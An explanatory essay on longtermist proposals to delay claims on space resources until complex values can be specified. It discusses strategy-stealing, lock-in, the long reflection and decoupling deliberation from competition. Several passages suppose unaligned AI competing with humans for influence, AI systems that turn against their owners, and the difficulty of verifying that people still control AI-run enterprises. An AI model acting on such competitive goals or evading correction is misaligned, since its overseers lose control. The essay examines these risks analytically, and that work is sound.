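# Delaying claims on the universe's resources until complex human values can be specified

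## Why the timing of resource claims could decide which values prevail

Proposals to delay claims on the universe's resources come from AI governance and from longtermism, the branch of ethics concerned with the very long-run future. Supporters want people to put off dividing *unclaimed resources* (matter, energy and territory that nobody yet owns or controls) until AI systems and institutions can pursue what people actually care about. Almost all of these resources are in space.

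*Easily specified goals*, such as profit, output or territory held, are simple to state and measure. *Complex values* are what people care about on reflection, and no short rule or simple measure captures them. Building an AI system or an institution that pursues complex values may be harder than building one that pursues an easily specified goal, and this extra difficulty is the *specification gap*. The gap may well close with time and research, which is the reason to delay claims on resources. If people or their machines divide the unclaimed resources before then, those with simple goals could take most of them, and closing the gap later would not recover those resources.

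### Why one might expect shares to persist

There is a serious argument that the timing of resource claims should not matter much. In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, Paul Christiano (2019) considered a world in which people control 99% of resources and unaligned AI, meaning AI with goals that its makers did not intend, controls 1%. He argued that these shares should roughly hold, because people could split their holdings into 99 blocks, each as large as the AI's, and have every block do whatever the AI does to gain influence. If the AI builds chip factories and invests the proceeds, so can the blocks. None of the hundred equal players would then have an edge, so people should expect to keep 99%.

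Copying the AI's strategy only helps people who don't share its goals if they can use what the strategy gains. So the argument concerns *flexible influence*, meaning money, power or resources that holders can use for whatever purpose they later choose. The *strategy-stealing assumption* is that a group can gain flexible influence as effectively as any equally resourced group, whatever values each holds.

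The mathematics comes from Jessica Taylor's post *strategies for coalitions in unit sum games*. In Taylor's model, n players each choose an action and receive a nonnegative share of a fixed prize, with the shares adding up to 1. The game is symmetric, meaning that if two players swap actions, they also swap shares. Taylor proved that, for any whole number k above 1, a coalition with at least (k − 1)/k of the players can secure at least (k − 1)/k of the prize on average, provided it knows what the other players plan to do. The coalition forms k − 1 teams, each the size of the opposing coalition, and each team draws its actions at random from the same distribution as the opponents. By symmetry, each team has the same expected share as the opponents, so the opponents' expected share is at most 1/k. Setting k = 100 gives Christiano's 99%.

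The guarantee is weaker for narrower majorities. A commenter on Taylor's post pointed out that in some games a coalition with just under two thirds of the players can get no more than half the prize. Minorities get no useful guarantee. Taylor built a symmetric game in which players choose among k options and the prize goes to those who chose the same option as the majority. If a majority coalition privately settles on one option at random, each outsider has a 1/k chance of guessing it, so with enough options the coalition takes nearly everything. The theorem is therefore reassuring for people who start with 99%, but not for people who have let their share fall below half.

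Claims on territory also fit the model badly. Taylor noted that the best way to gain resources depends on where one stands, so copying a rival means translating its approach to one's own circumstances, and it is not obvious how. Copying also requires knowing the rival's plan before acting. In a contest that runs for decades, people can watch, learn and catch up. But if a star system goes to whoever reaches it first, anyone who waits to see the rival's plan will arrive too late to claim it.

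### How easily specified goals could break the symmetry

Christiano listed eleven ways in which the assumption could fail. Lukas Finnveden, who has written on AI and the long-run future, sorted nine of them into three groups. Some failures arise because certain goals make it easier to gain flexible influence. Others arise because the real world is not zero-sum. A group can threaten to destroy value as a bargaining tool, or can want others to have less, and a small group can contribute little to shared efforts such as preventing extinction while relying on larger groups to protect it. The remaining failures arise because people want more than influence. They also want to stay alive, stay sane while in touch with the rest of the world, and satisfy many ordinary preferences.

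Delaying resource claims addresses failures that arise because some goals make influence easier to gain. Three of these failures are about specification. AI systems and institutions may be easier to build for goals that are easy to check, and simple goals may be easier to coordinate around. Delay does little about threats, free-riding or the wish to stay alive.

News websites show how all three could work. Suppose one company wants its recommendation system to maximise clicks, and another wants its system to serve readers' real interests. Engineers can count every reader's clicks within seconds and train the first system on billions of examples. It may take years to learn whether an article served a reader's interests, if anyone ever does, and even the reader may not be sure. The first company will probably have a better-tuned system within months. It can also pay its editors by the click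 and replace those who miss their targets, whereas nobody knows how to write an equivalent contract for serving readers' interests. And if it wants to merge with a rival that also cares only about clicks, the two can split the advertising revenue by formula. Two companies with different ideas of what readers need would have to resolve that disagreement before merging.

Christiano gave a strong reply to part of this in the discussion below the post. He suggested that people with complex values could give an AI an interim goal instead of those values. A user could ask the AI to earn money and keep the user in control of whatever business earns it, which sounds nearly as simple as asking for profit. The user can work out later what the money is for. If that works, the complexity of anyone's final values hardly matters during the contest.

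The difficulty is that control is harder to observe than profit. A company's accounts show its profit, but not whether a person still controls it when far more capable systems run it, and Christiano granted in the same discussion that a user may be unable to tell. Wei Dai, who raised many of the objections there, complained that Christiano's notion of a user's "short-term preferences" was narrow when the issue was safety (schedule this appointment) and broad when the issue was competitiveness (gain flexible influence). Christiano answered that he meant the broad sense, preferences on reflection, and doubted that the ambiguity hid an important problem. The exchange did not settle the matter, but it suggests that during a race people would need to specify something like "gain influence, and keep it ours". This is harder to specify than "gain influence", and though nobody knows how much harder,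 the gap seems smaller than the one between profit and everything people care about.

### From a head start to lock-in

A temporary disadvantage may not matter if competition for resources never ends. Christiano allowed that unaligned AI might have a one-time advantage if it cared more than people do about the distant future, but thought the basic dynamics of strategy-stealing would still hold. Dai replied that even a one-time advantage could mean losing much of the universe's potential value. The same disagreement applies to a temporary specification gap, and the answer depends on whether there is a moment when most of the resources are claimed.

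That moment could come when people start claiming resources in space. The philosopher William MacAskill gives two reasons in *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), an essay from Forethought, a research organisation that studies how to handle explosive AI progress. The first is that a single country or company could turn a temporary technological lead into permanent material superiority by claiming resources in the solar system that nobody owns. The sun gives off about a billion times as much energy as reaches Earth, so whoever harvested it first could outgrow all rivals without using force. That would be a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead large enough for one actor to dominate all others. The second is that almost all the resources anyone will ever use lie outside the solar system, and their allocation could shape the future for a very long time.

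MacAskill argues in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) that if star systems turn out to be *defence-dominant*, meaning much easier to hold than to take, their first distribution could last indefinitely, so the rule that produced it would matter a great deal. "Finders keepers" favours whoever is most powerful when settlement begins, an auction favours whoever is richest, and a principled formula might be misguided. Owners could trade or give away star systems later, but they would bargain from the positions that the first distribution gave them.

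The premise that defenders would hold a lasting advantage is open to doubt. MacAskill acknowledges that castles and trench warfare once favored defenders and that attackers eventually overcame both. The case for a lasting advantage next time depends on technology reaching a point where no new weapon upsets the balance. Much of the argument therefore rests on a conjecture about a very distant state of engineering.

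A division that lasts like this is usually called *lock-in*, though the definition is looser than the word suggests. *AGI and Lock-in*, by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, defines a feature of the world as locking in at a given time if its long-run outcome is notably uncertain beforehand and much less uncertain afterwards, with far fewer outcomes keeping a non-trivial probability. Values lock in globally when all powerful actors hold values from a much reduced range and are very unlikely to adopt any from outside it. Change can still be possible after lock-in. For MacAskill, a central case is a ruling group that could change its mind but never will. Since "notable" uncertainty comes in degrees, there is also no sharp boundary between lock-in and the ordinary influence of the past.

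Sceptics can reply that history has constantly changed and that the effects of almost every past event have washed out. MacAskill answers that past rulers died, could not fix the next generation's values, and could not set up institutions that would reliably follow their wishes. He argues that advanced AI might remove all of these limits. Still, the estimate in the Forethought essay is moderate, with the expected variance in the value of the future falling by about a third this century.

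Lock-in may also begin earlier than it appears to. A government that secures ten years in power can use them to secure twenty more, and then forty. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". Leaving space unclaimed might therefore not prevent lock-in, because an actor could pass the point of no return on Earth before anyone claims resources in space.

### Ownership, use and non-use

"Claiming" a resource can mean owning it, using it or merely disturbing it, and any of these can be delayed. For example, governments could license companies to mine a metal-rich asteroid while leaving its ownership undecided. They could settle the ownership, say by giving every living person an equal share, but leave undecided what the owners will do with it. Or they could agree that nobody goes near it, which would preserve the metal and leave both its ownership and its use undecided.

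Fixed shares remove the reward for arriving first, but they do not address the specification gap, because an owner's AI system may still manage the share for a purpose the owner would reject on reflection. Leaving ownership undecided while allowing free use protects very little. Whoever mines the asteroid gains money, equipment and experience, and once the metal has gone into a factory there is nothing left to divide. A ban on touching the asteroid prevents this, but nobody can use the metal in the meantime.

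Existing space law is weakest in regulating use, so a company might be able to gain a head start without owning anything. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bars states from appropriating the Moon and other celestial bodies but permits them to use outer space. Barentine and Venkatesan (2026) observe in *The Outer Space Treaty Won’t Save Us From Ourselves* that the treaty treats peaceful scientific exploration as equal to other uses, and that its enforcement mechanisms are weak and depend on the parties' goodwill. It is unclear which private uses would violate the treaty, according to Forethought, and the United States takes a very permissive view of private extraction.

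### What waiting would have to achieve

In plain terms, the idea is to keep the largest prizes off the table until people can pursue complex values as effectively as profit or territory, and only then decide who gets what. The proposals fall into four families:

- A *long reflection* is a period in which a secure humanity avoids irreversible choices while it works out what is of value.
- A *claim moratorium* is an agreement that nobody will take or own certain resources for a stated time, or until some stated condition holds.
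- Expiring agreements let governments make rules now, but the rules lapse after a set period unless governments renew them.
- A *shared endowment* gives resources to everyone jointly, or in fixed shares, whoever reaches them first.

Instead of pausing, some people who accept the problem would let AI systems compete for flexible influence on humans' behalf while humans deliberate safely at their own speed. It is much easier to win support for this than for a moratorium because nobody has to stop growing. But the approach depends on the strategy-stealing assumption holding at least roughly, so it is least reliable where the specification gap is widest. Dai pointed out that people who rely on the assumption in this way are adopting it as a goal, which they must work to make true.

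The option to delay claims may not last long. Forethought's *ForeWord* (2026) announced a podcast episode in which Avi Parrack and Tom Davidson discuss why SpaceX could give the United States around 99% of the world's launch capacity once its Starship rocket is flying. They also discuss what a first mover in the solar system would gain, including scarce orbital slots, more chances to iterate, and mass it wouldn't have to launch from Earth.

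Waiting would remove the advantage of easily specified goals only if the specification gap narrowed in the meantime and the holders of simple goals did not gain too much elsewhere. Otherwise, it would only postpone the contest between simple and complex values. A moratorium on claiming asteroids would not stop a company from building factories, rockets and AI systems on Earth, and even a small advantage in growth compounds.

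The wait would also have to be enforceable against *defection*, which means taking resources, or preparing to, while others keep the agreement. On Earth, states can watch one another and retaliate. In deep space, according to Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe*, violations have to be prevented because nobody could punish them afterwards. One suggested remedy is to put a superintelligent AI on every colonising probe as a guard. The guard would have to follow its instructions faithfully, far from any human who could correct it. A rule against seizing other people's territory is much simpler to state than complex values are, but enforcing it this way still requires some of the skill in specifying goals that the wait is supposed to allow time to develop.

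## Philosophical arguments for reflecting first, and objections to them

Toby Ord and William MacAskill, the philosophers who popularised the long reflection, asked what humanity should do with its power once it was no longer in danger of destroying itself, a broader question than who should own the universe's resources. They answered that people should first work out what is worth doing, and put off anything irreversible until then. MacAskill described the idea in two podcast interviews in 2018, and Ord built it into a strategy for humanity in *The Precipice* (2020), a book about threats to human survival.

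### Security first, then reflection, then expansion

Ord's strategy has three stages. Humanity first reaches *existential security*, where the risk of extinction or equally permanent ruin is low and stays low. The long reflection comes second. People set about achieving humanity's potential, which might include settling other star systems, only after the reflection. The risk has to stay low because, according to *What is existential security*, a commentary on the book, even a very small annual risk makes catastrophe almost certain in the end. A civilisation with a 0.1% risk every year would have about one chance in 22,000 of lasting 10,000 years.

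In *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* (2020), an interview by Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, Ord compared the first stage to putting out a fire and fitting alarms and sprinklers, which sensible people would do before planning how to use their resources. He was describing what humanity would do if everyone in the past, present and future acted as a single agent, and didn't claim that real politics works like this. The reflection would have to reach a consensus that people might still accept in a thousand years. Ord thought current political debate fell far short of that, and he expected fights over the process.

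*Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020) excerpts interviews in which MacAskill described the middle stage in more detail. He imagined perhaps 10 billion people spending 10,000 years debating what is of value, with far better technology and knowledge than today's. They would commit only to things that look good on almost any moral view, such as more empathy, more cooperation and a better understanding of the world. AI systems could do moral philosophy and offer arguments, but people would make the judgments, at least at first. MacAskill thought it would be reckless to tell a very capable AI to figure out what is right and then do it, even though he was sympathetic to the view that there are moral facts to find.

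People might still disagree after reflecting. MacAskill suggested that some parts of civilisation could then pursue art and ordinary flourishing while others pursued pure bliss, since the universe has room for both. He also considered giving each of ten billion people an equal share of the universe and letting them trade. He expected this to turn out pretty well, but worried that if one moral view is correct, many owners might miss it.

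Hilary Greaves and colleagues were more guarded in the 2019 research agenda of the Global Priorities Institute, then a research centre at Oxford. They wrote that a long reflection "may be argued" to be warranted before an irreversible decision such as spreading to the stars. They left open whether humanity is likely to face a situation that calls for one, and how to carry it out.

### The argument step by step

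The first premise is moral uncertainty. Aristotle was very clever and took ethics seriously, but still defended slavery. MacAskill infers that people today are probably making equally bad mistakes without noticing. In *The Long Reflection*, an excerpt from his book, Ord (2020) acknowledges that persecution has declined over the centuries but points to the billions of animals in the modern meat industry.

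*For A Deep Reflection* (2026), by a writer at Forethought, shows how much moral mistakes could matter. If people had settled space a few hundred years ago, they might have spread slavery across the galaxy. The choice between respectable moral theories matters just as much. Totalism measures how good a population is by adding up everyone's welfare. Critical-level views add up how far each person's welfare is above or below some threshold. Take 10 trillion people who each have a welfare of 1, and set the threshold at 2. Totalism gives this world a value of plus 10 trillion, and the critical-level view gives it minus 10 trillion. Philosophers can't yet say whether filling the galaxy with such people would be a triumph or a disaster.

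The second premise is that mistakes in claiming the universe's resources may be irreversible. Most moral mistakes on Earth can be corrected, at least for later generations. But a distribution of star systems might be permanent if they are easier to defend than to attack, and nobody can recall a probe that has left for another galaxy at close to the speed of light.

The third premise is that delay costs little. MacAskill compared humanity to someone choosing a career, who should surely spend more than a few minutes thinking about it. Earth will remain habitable for at least half a billion years and stars will burn for perhaps 100 trillion, so even a million years of thought would use up a tiny part of the time available. (The physical cost also depends on how fast matter drifts out of reach, which is a question for cosmologists.)

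Put together, the premises seem to favour waiting, but they leave something out. Suppose that acting now would lead to a good future with probability *p*, and that acting after a wait would do so with probability *q*. The wait uses up a fraction *c* of the resources and has a probability *r* of going wrong altogether, through war, stagnation or a rival who takes everything. If a good future's value is proportional to its resources, and a bad one is worth nothing, waiting is better on average when

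*q* (1 − *c*)(1 − *r*) > *p*.

If *p* is 30%, *q* is 40% and *c* is close to zero, waiting is worthwhile only if *r* is below 25%. So even if the loss from delay is tiny, the case for waiting depends much more on how far reflection would improve the odds and how safe the wait would be. Ord's strategy puts security first to keep *r* small, but guarding against extinction doesn't prevent a competitor from ignoring the wait or a society from deliberating badly.

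### Which step the specification gap strengthens

The specification gap mainly strengthens the step about irreversibility. In the original argument, humanity might lock in a moral mistake of an unknown kind. With a specification gap, the mistake would predictably favor goals that are easy to write down.

The difficulty of specifying complex values also gives people with no moral uncertainty a reason to wait. Someone may be certain that a good future consists of deep friendships and great art, but have no AI system that can pursue those things as well as a rival's system pursues territory. Better methods for specifying goals would help this person, but more philosophy wouldn't.

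The wait could therefore end much sooner than the one Ord and MacAskill had in mind. It would have to last only until the specification gap closed, which could happen while people still disagreed about what is ultimately of value. But reflection alone might never close the gap, because even after a thousand years of it, people could have a good account of the good life that no engineer knew how to specify to a machine.

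### How long, and how literally

The proposed lengths differ enormously. Most of those below come from *Long reflection*, a topic page on the Effective Altruism Forum, or from the interviews that MichaelA collected.

| Who proposed it | Suggested length |
|---|---|
| MacAskill, January 2018 | 10,000 years |
| MacAskill, September 2018 | Perhaps a million years |
| Wei Dai, 2019 | Thousands or millions of years |
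| Greaves and colleagues, 2019 | Perhaps tens of thousands of years |
| Ord, 2020 | Centuries or more |
| Ord, 2026 | Ideally thousands of years |
| *For A Deep Reflection*, 2026 | A few years, with AI doing much of the thinking |

Nobody derived these numbers from a model of how long moral progress takes. They are better read as statements about how long a delay would be worth accepting. Ord told interviewers in 2020 that the reflection could take as long as necessary, and in the book he compared it to the Renaissance, when intellectual projects ran for centuries while ordinary life went on. He also didn't require people to finish reflecting, only to have enough confidence in the broad shape of their aims before each bold step that might be irreversible.

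In July 2026, commenting on Dai's post *The Long (Self-)Correction*, Ord explained how literally to take the idea. He wanted to continue the messy mixture of philosophy, politics, civil society and religion that has improved morality over the past three thousand years, and to remove the traps where it could get stuck. He didn't want a formal institution for moral progress, because trying to formalise the process could trap it. He thought thousands of years would be ideal, and had calculated that humanity could wait up to millions of years before losing an appreciable fraction of the future.

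He also said that he had always imagined the reflection taking place before anyone built superintelligent AI, while people used narrower and safer tools such as theorem provers. He thought MacAskill had imagined the same order, but that is hard to reconcile with the 2018 interviews, where MacAskill spoke of a world that had already solved the problem of controlling AI and had AI systems running its economy.

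If the reflection comes before superintelligence, somebody has to hold back AI development as well as space settlement, and far more actors would want to break an agreement to delay both. If it comes after, people will already have entrusted their affairs to powerful AI systems, and the gap between human values and their specification will have caused some harm by the time the reflection starts.

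Some supporters think AI could make the wait short. *For A Deep Reflection* grants that nobody will freeze progress for a thousand years, but argues that AI-assisted thinking might achieve more in a few years than people could in that thousand. A reader objected that long chains of reasoning accumulate errors unless people test them against the world, in ethics as elsewhere, and so preferred to reflect while expanding. This is a reasonable worry about untested ethical reasoning but a weak reason to expand into space, because by the time people learn that they have settled a galaxy badly, it may be too late to fix it.

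MacAskill now treats the long reflection as one option among several. In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), he uses "viatopia" to mean any intermediate state of society that is on track for a near-best future, and lists features it might have, including abundance, very low catastrophic risk and good procedures for collective debate. This proposal is easier to defend than a fixed programme of reflection, but it gives less guidance on what anyone should refrain from doing.

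### Hanson on control and conformity

The economist Robin Hanson published the best-known attack on the long reflection in 2021. In the excerpts that open *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection*, an online discussion of his critique, he first observes that irreversible change is ordinary. Many people make small local choices that happen to point the same way, and within a few decades these add up to changes that society could reverse only at enormous cost. No single choice is momentous, so there is never an obvious time to forbid one. Hanson thinks that preventing such change for centuries would take far more intrusive coordination than preventing nuclear war or pandemics, and that this coordination would deserve to be called a world government.

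His second objection is that generations who had known only a static world of discussion about values might come to think it the proper way to live. And if ending the wait required a strong consensus, a small group could veto every proposal, and the wait might continue forever.

Ord regards the first objection as a straw man. He wrote in 2026 that neither he nor MacAskill had proposed banning all new technologies and choices until the reflection was over. They wanted to delay radical ones, such as superintelligence or scattering humanity across the galaxy, until people could establish that the risk was low or unavoidable. As for world government, Ord had guessed in *The Precipice* that security would need only a minimum of binding international constraints.

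The reply is fair, but it depends on being able to tell radical choices from ordinary ones. *The Precipice* also gives genetic changes to human biology as an example of a possibly irreversible step, and parents could make those changes one child at a time. AI systems improve through thousands of small advances, few of which look radical. For technologies like these, Hanson's point about accumulating local choices still holds.

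Hanson's objection has much less force against a moratorium on claims in space. Launching a probe towards another star is a distinct event, and only a few organisations will be able to do it for some time. Hanson allowed that people might slow change "in a few limited areas for limited times" to think about especially important actions, and a temporary ban on interstellar claims fits that description well. A ban on mining asteroids fits it less well, since mining could become an ordinary industry with many participants.

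The objection about conformity and vetoes is harder to avoid because it applies even to a narrow moratorium. Participants in the online discussion replied that most of human history was static compared with the period since the Industrial Revolution, so people may be well suited to a slow-changing world. But Hanson worried that people would be content in such a world and never leave it, and the reply only addresses the concern that they would be miserable.

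Others said that even an endless reflection would be better than what might happen without one. They were thinking of Hanson's book *The Age of Em*, which describes an economy run by computer emulations of human brains. One participant concluded that Hanson didn't care whether the future contained what people now value. Hanson answered that the world in the book probably has more of what he values than today's world does, and that he would prefer it, unconstrained, to an eternal long reflection. He also doubted that the constraints people chose after reflecting would improve matters. The dispute is therefore partly about how social control works and partly about how much anyone should want to steer the future.

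### Fixing some rules to keep the rest open

A rule that reliably stops any group from locking in its values is itself a kind of lock-in. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill calls this the lock-in paradox. A society that allowed everything would leave the outcome to whichever group was most willing to suppress the others, so society has to lock in a few institutions to prevent a more complete lock-in of values.

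In the notes to *The Precipice*, Ord considered locking in nothing except the minimising of lock-in. Ord found this idea elegant but thought people could improve on it. For example, a society that preserves its options shouldn't be free to choose extinction casually, since that would remove every other option. Yet it is just possible that people would one day have good reason to choose it. So Ord preferred to delay such choices or require a large supermajority for them, as constitutions do. This makes a rule very difficult to overturn without making it permanent.

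But supermajority rules bring back Hanson's veto. If settling space requires 80% support, any group with 21% of the votes can block it forever, and if the ban lapses unless 80% vote to renew it, the same group can end it. Any constitution must give somebody this power, and whoever sets the default decides who gets it. The paradox therefore means that people must make one consequential choice before any reflection, though it doesn't refute the case for waiting.

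A related objection is that humanity would have to make many such choices before the reflection could begin. The topic page *Long reflection* attributes this objection to Hanson and to Felix Stocker, who wrote about the proposal in 2020. Almost eliminating existential risk would probably require large, irreversible decisions about global governance, cognitive enhancement and perhaps space settlement, which are the decisions people were supposed to reflect on first. If so, security and reflection cannot be separate stages.

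In his 2026 comments, Ord accepted that "eliminate all traps, then reflect" is a simplification. He expects most traps to develop slowly enough for people to notice and avoid them along the way. The book had already said that some ethical questions might be too urgent to wait until humanity is secure. These qualifications make the proposal more realistic but less tidy, and reflection can no longer be assumed to begin from a safe and neutral position.

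Efforts to make humanity safe could undermine a moratorium on resource claims. A government might argue, perhaps correctly, that safety requires placing defensive systems, or settlements that could survive a disaster on Earth, throughout the solar system. But by the time it had finished, it would have the control over resources that the moratorium was meant to keep anyone from gaining.

### Whether reflection would improve anything

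These arguments assume that reflection would improve people's values. In Dwarkesh Patel's 2022 interview *Will MacAskill*, Patel asked whether moral progress might be a random walk, in which case people today could hold unusually good values by luck, and another thousand years of change could make them worse. MacAskill replied that moral progress isn't random, because good arguments influence what people believe. But he called this a weak force, and the long reflection is meant to let it guide the outcome before anyone does anything drastic.

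This reply is a significant concession, because a weak force decides the outcome only where stronger ones are absent. People would have to keep money, status and political power from shaping the debate for as long as it lasted. MacAskill also said in the interview that the abolition of slavery, feminism and democracy were gains that could easily not have happened. That makes Patel's worry more pressing, because people could lose values that they reached partly by luck.

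Dai (2026), in *The Long (Self-)Correction*, raised a deeper doubt about the people doing the reflecting. Dai believes that humans are bad at philosophy and long-range strategy and don't realise how bad they are, whereas the phrase "long reflection" suggests that they have merely lacked the time to think. Humans also care a great deal about status, which discourages careful thought, and are easy to manipulate with flattery or plausible arguments. They don't understand philosophy well enough to know how to fix this. Dai therefore wants a long process of "self-correction" before anyone builds very powerful AI, and admits that it may fail. Dai has some hope because humans have, somewhat mysteriously, made progress on these problems over a very long time.

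Ord agreed with so much of this that he considered the two proposals parts of the same thing, but he and Dai still disagree about the order. Dai thinks that security can come only once the self-correction is largely complete, because a flawed humanity could go wrong early in the process, or end it too soon out of collective overconfidence. Ord would still deal with the immediate dangers first. If Dai is right, people would have to start waiting while *r* in the inequality above was still large, and reduce it during the wait.

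One of Dai's readers added that small differences in procedure might lead to very different conclusions. Someone who reads world history before philosophy may end up with different values from someone who reads them in the opposite order, even if both have perfect memories and unlimited time. Other readers doubted that people have "true values" to discover in unfamiliar situations, and thought people partly make up their values as they go. MacAskill had said in 2018 that if well-informed people with vast amounts of time failed to agree, he would become more suspicious of the idea that there is a moral fact of the matter. In that case, waiting might still help people avoid cults and obvious errors, but they would also need a way to divide resources among those who still disagreed.

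The philosopher Lukas Gloor, in a 2018 essay that MichaelA quotes, criticises the idea that ensuring humanity's survival is enough because wiser descendants can decide the rest. He argues that if careful and modest altruists control the future, people have already averted most of the bad outcomes. He expects most suffering to come from futures in which events pass a point of no return and such people never get control. A long reflection would therefore be safest in the worlds that need it least. The same may be true of a moratorium on claims, which would be easiest to keep if powerful actors were already patient.

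### Decoupling deliberation from competition

In 2021 Paul Christiano proposed an alternative in which nobody would have to stop competing. He wanted to *decouple* deliberation from competition, so that the outcome of people's deliberation wouldn't depend on the competition around them. He used "deliberation" to mean thinking about what one wants, learning from others and resolving disagreements, and "competition" to include making money, running political campaigns, advertising and fighting wars. He worried that competition changes the people who engage in it, pushing them to delegate decisions to whatever AI is available first and to adopt whichever ideologies spread best.

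Christiano explained this with two rivals, Alice and Bob, who disagree about what they want. They could agree to stop competing while they work it out. But if Alice's economy grows during the truce and Bob's doesn't, she will be in a stronger position when it ends, so they would also have to halt any economic development that could give either an advantage later. Christiano didn't dismiss the idea, but he thought it too uncertain and distant to rely on.

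They could instead compete now and deliberate afterwards, but years of competition will have changed them both. By the time Alice thinks about the good life, she may have spent thirty years learning to win.

Aligned AI could remove this problem. Alice and Bob each hand the competition to AI systems, which make money, fight if necessary and keep their owners safe. The systems accumulate flexible influence, and once Alice has decided what she wants, she tells her AI how to use that influence. Her own contribution to the competition would soon be negligible next to her AI's, so she would lose little by withdrawing. Pausing is the special case of decoupling in which deliberation finishes before competition starts.

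The scheme works only if the AI systems are aligned. If Alice can only build a competitive AI by giving it a desire to compete for its own sake, it will eventually compete with her as well. The future would then depend on the goals that capable AI systems most readily acquire. Christiano thought it was clear that people's answers to moral questions shouldn't depend on which values are easiest to give an AI, which is close to saying that decoupling requires a small specification gap.

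Even a small gap can cause trouble. Suppose Bob's AI only has to maximise his holdings and increases them by 10% a year. Alice's AI also has to keep her informed and in control, and it increases her holdings by 9% a year. If they start with equal holdings, Bob will have about 71% of the total after a century, even though neither will have deliberated better than the other. Under a successful pause, their holdings would still be equal.

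### What the two rivals cannot separate

Christiano acknowledged limits to the idea. The most serious is persuasion, for which he had no clean solution. Alice and Bob need to talk, because other people know things they don't and contact with others helps people stay sane. But each also has a motive to mislead the other, and to become smarter quickly to do it better. They could agree early on to avoid manipulation, but they would have to define it first. Or they could deliberate apart, perhaps for a very long time, but then they might find it hard to reconvene because neither could be sure that the other hadn't turned hostile.

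A reader of the proposal noticed a related problem with the AI systems. If an AI does what its owner intends, an enemy can attack by changing the owner's intentions. Competition also keeps producing strange new situations in which the owner has no settled intentions, so the AI must go back and ask. This draws the owner into the contest that the AI was supposed to handle.

The second limit is that bargaining power shifts while people deliberate. At the start, neither Alice nor Bob knows who will end up more powerful, so both would promise to treat the loser well. If they deliberate slowly while their AI systems compete at full speed, the winner may be clear before they have agreed on anything. If the winner is Bob, he no longer has a reason to make that promise. They could rush into a compromise, but that would be a poor substitute for deliberation.

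Christiano suggested some remedies, which he admitted were pretty weird. Alice and Bob might isolate themselves from news of the competition until they had reached a better agreement. Or they might agree to divide the resources long afterwards, based on an accurate prediction of what they would have agreed to had they never learned who won. Both require the eventual winner to keep a promise that there may be nobody left to enforce. An early moratorium has an advantage here because it happens before anyone has won, so the parties can't know the result.

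The last limit is that perfect decoupling would protect people who hold false beliefs or don't plan, whereas competition wears them down. Christiano imagined three such people. Alice never thinks about what her resources are for, Bob belongs to a community whose habits of reasoning lead it to insane conclusions, and Charlie is so careless that, given enough time, he is bound to build a misaligned AI or drive himself mad. Today all three would probably lose influence to more sensible people. Under decoupling they would keep their shares, and the rest of the world could only hope that they became more sensible.

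Some milder kinds of competition might preserve the discipline without the harm. Christiano suggested that states could compete to be good places to live, or that people could accept temporary restrictions until they had shown some competence. On balance he remained comfortable with decoupling competition from deliberation, but he called his view unsettled. He also expected political difficulties, because people who are good at advertising or shouting would lose an advantage, and those who simply want something to spread from Earth throughout the universe benefit from leaving the two coupled.

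### Dai's objections to decoupling

Dai thought Christiano had understated the loss of discipline, because competition may be the main reason deliberation has ever worked. Dai argued that the European Enlightenment's standards of reasoning spread largely through conquest, or because other societies adopted them to avoid conquest or to match European living standards. Without such pressure, societies might drift or slide backwards, and nobody knows how to prevent that. Christiano replied that he saw little evidence for permanent backsliding in a world with secure property and a good life for everyone, and that threats of violence and insecure property seem to contribute to many of the cases where societies do backslide.

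Dai granted that there could be no direct evidence about permanent backsliding, since nobody can see the far future, but suggested two ways it could happen. People use beliefs, like clothes, partly to signal loyalty or intelligence, so standards of reasoning may drift as fashions do. New technologies can also upset those standards unintentionally, as Dai thought cable news and social media already had. In the past, groups that happened to find better standards outcompeted the others. If decoupling ends that competition, something else has to counteract the drift.

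Dai also asked why people would still think carefully once their AI systems were looking after their interests. At present people argue partly to gain status, allies and careers. If none of that depended on arguing well, Dai could not see what else would motivate people to do it, or how anyone could predict the quality of future deliberation from that of past deliberation.

Dai expected people to lose well over half of the future's potential value by failing to deliberate correctly, including by getting their AI systems to lock in bad ideas. Christiano guessed that they would lose 10% through mistakes that the wisest people alive could avoid and another 10% through harder ones. He thought competition might halve the first loss but would do little about the second. These are guesses, and neither writer offered a way to test them. But even on Christiano's figures, bad deliberation is a problem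 comparable in importance to AI alignment, and he thought it received between a tenth and a hundredth of the investment that alignment did.

Dai's argument also counts against a long pause, perhaps more strongly, because a pause suppresses competition directly and one lasting thousands of years would leave plenty of time for drift. The argument counts much less against a moratorium that covers only resources in space, because people, firms and states would still compete on Earth. That competition would preserve the discipline Dai values, but it would also let holders of easily specified goals keep gaining on Earth.

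In Christiano and Dai's discussion, a reader pointed out that unrestrained competition to settle space would push people to launch ships as early and as fast as possible, and that some would go where they could never again communicate with the rest of humanity. Alice and Bob could then no longer deliberate together. Christiano answered that he expected strong global coordination before anyone colonised space, and that digital minds would have had an enormous amount of time to bargain by then. He conceded that biological humans think much more slowly. He had imagined them having ten years or more, maybe a generation, but said even this might be unrealistic.

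His best guess, which he did not think very likely, was that many people would take years or decades to make up their minds, and that others would first reach rapid agreements to protect them from a large competitive loss. He hoped to avoid a general pause on Earth but still expected to need an early settlement about space, which would have to set out what people who decide quickly may take while others are still deliberating.

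## Policy designs for keeping claims open

To reach the early settlement about space that Christiano expected, governments would have to agree on which resources to leave alone and for how long, what would end the restriction, and who could declare it over. Existing proposals differ greatly on these points and often cover them in a sentence or two.

| Design | What it freezes | For how long | What ends the freeze | Who decides |
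|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on space resources | Ownership, use or both | A set term, or no stated end | The end of the term, or a new treaty | The states that sign |
| Approval before any claim | Claims without permission | No stated end | Permission, one claim at a time | The UN or another multilateral body |
| Ban with a trigger | Nothing at first, then whatever the treaty lists | From the trigger onwards | Whatever the treaty specifies | The signatories, and whoever measures the trigger |
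| Clause on leaving the solar system | Travel and ownership beyond it | Until governments agree on rules | International agreement | Governments jointly |
| Expiring terms | Any permanent settlement | About 20 years | Renewal or replacement | Whoever can renew the terms or block renewal |
| Equal tradeable shares | The first division only | Until owners sell | Sales | Each owner |
| Inalienable shares or public ownership | The division itself | No stated end | A change in the law | Legislators or a public body |
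| Cap on early sales | Most of each person's share | While the cap lasts | Removal of the cap | Whoever sets the cap |

A design neutralises an early advantage if whoever is ahead ends up with no more than anyone else. Most of these designs only delay the benefit of being ahead.

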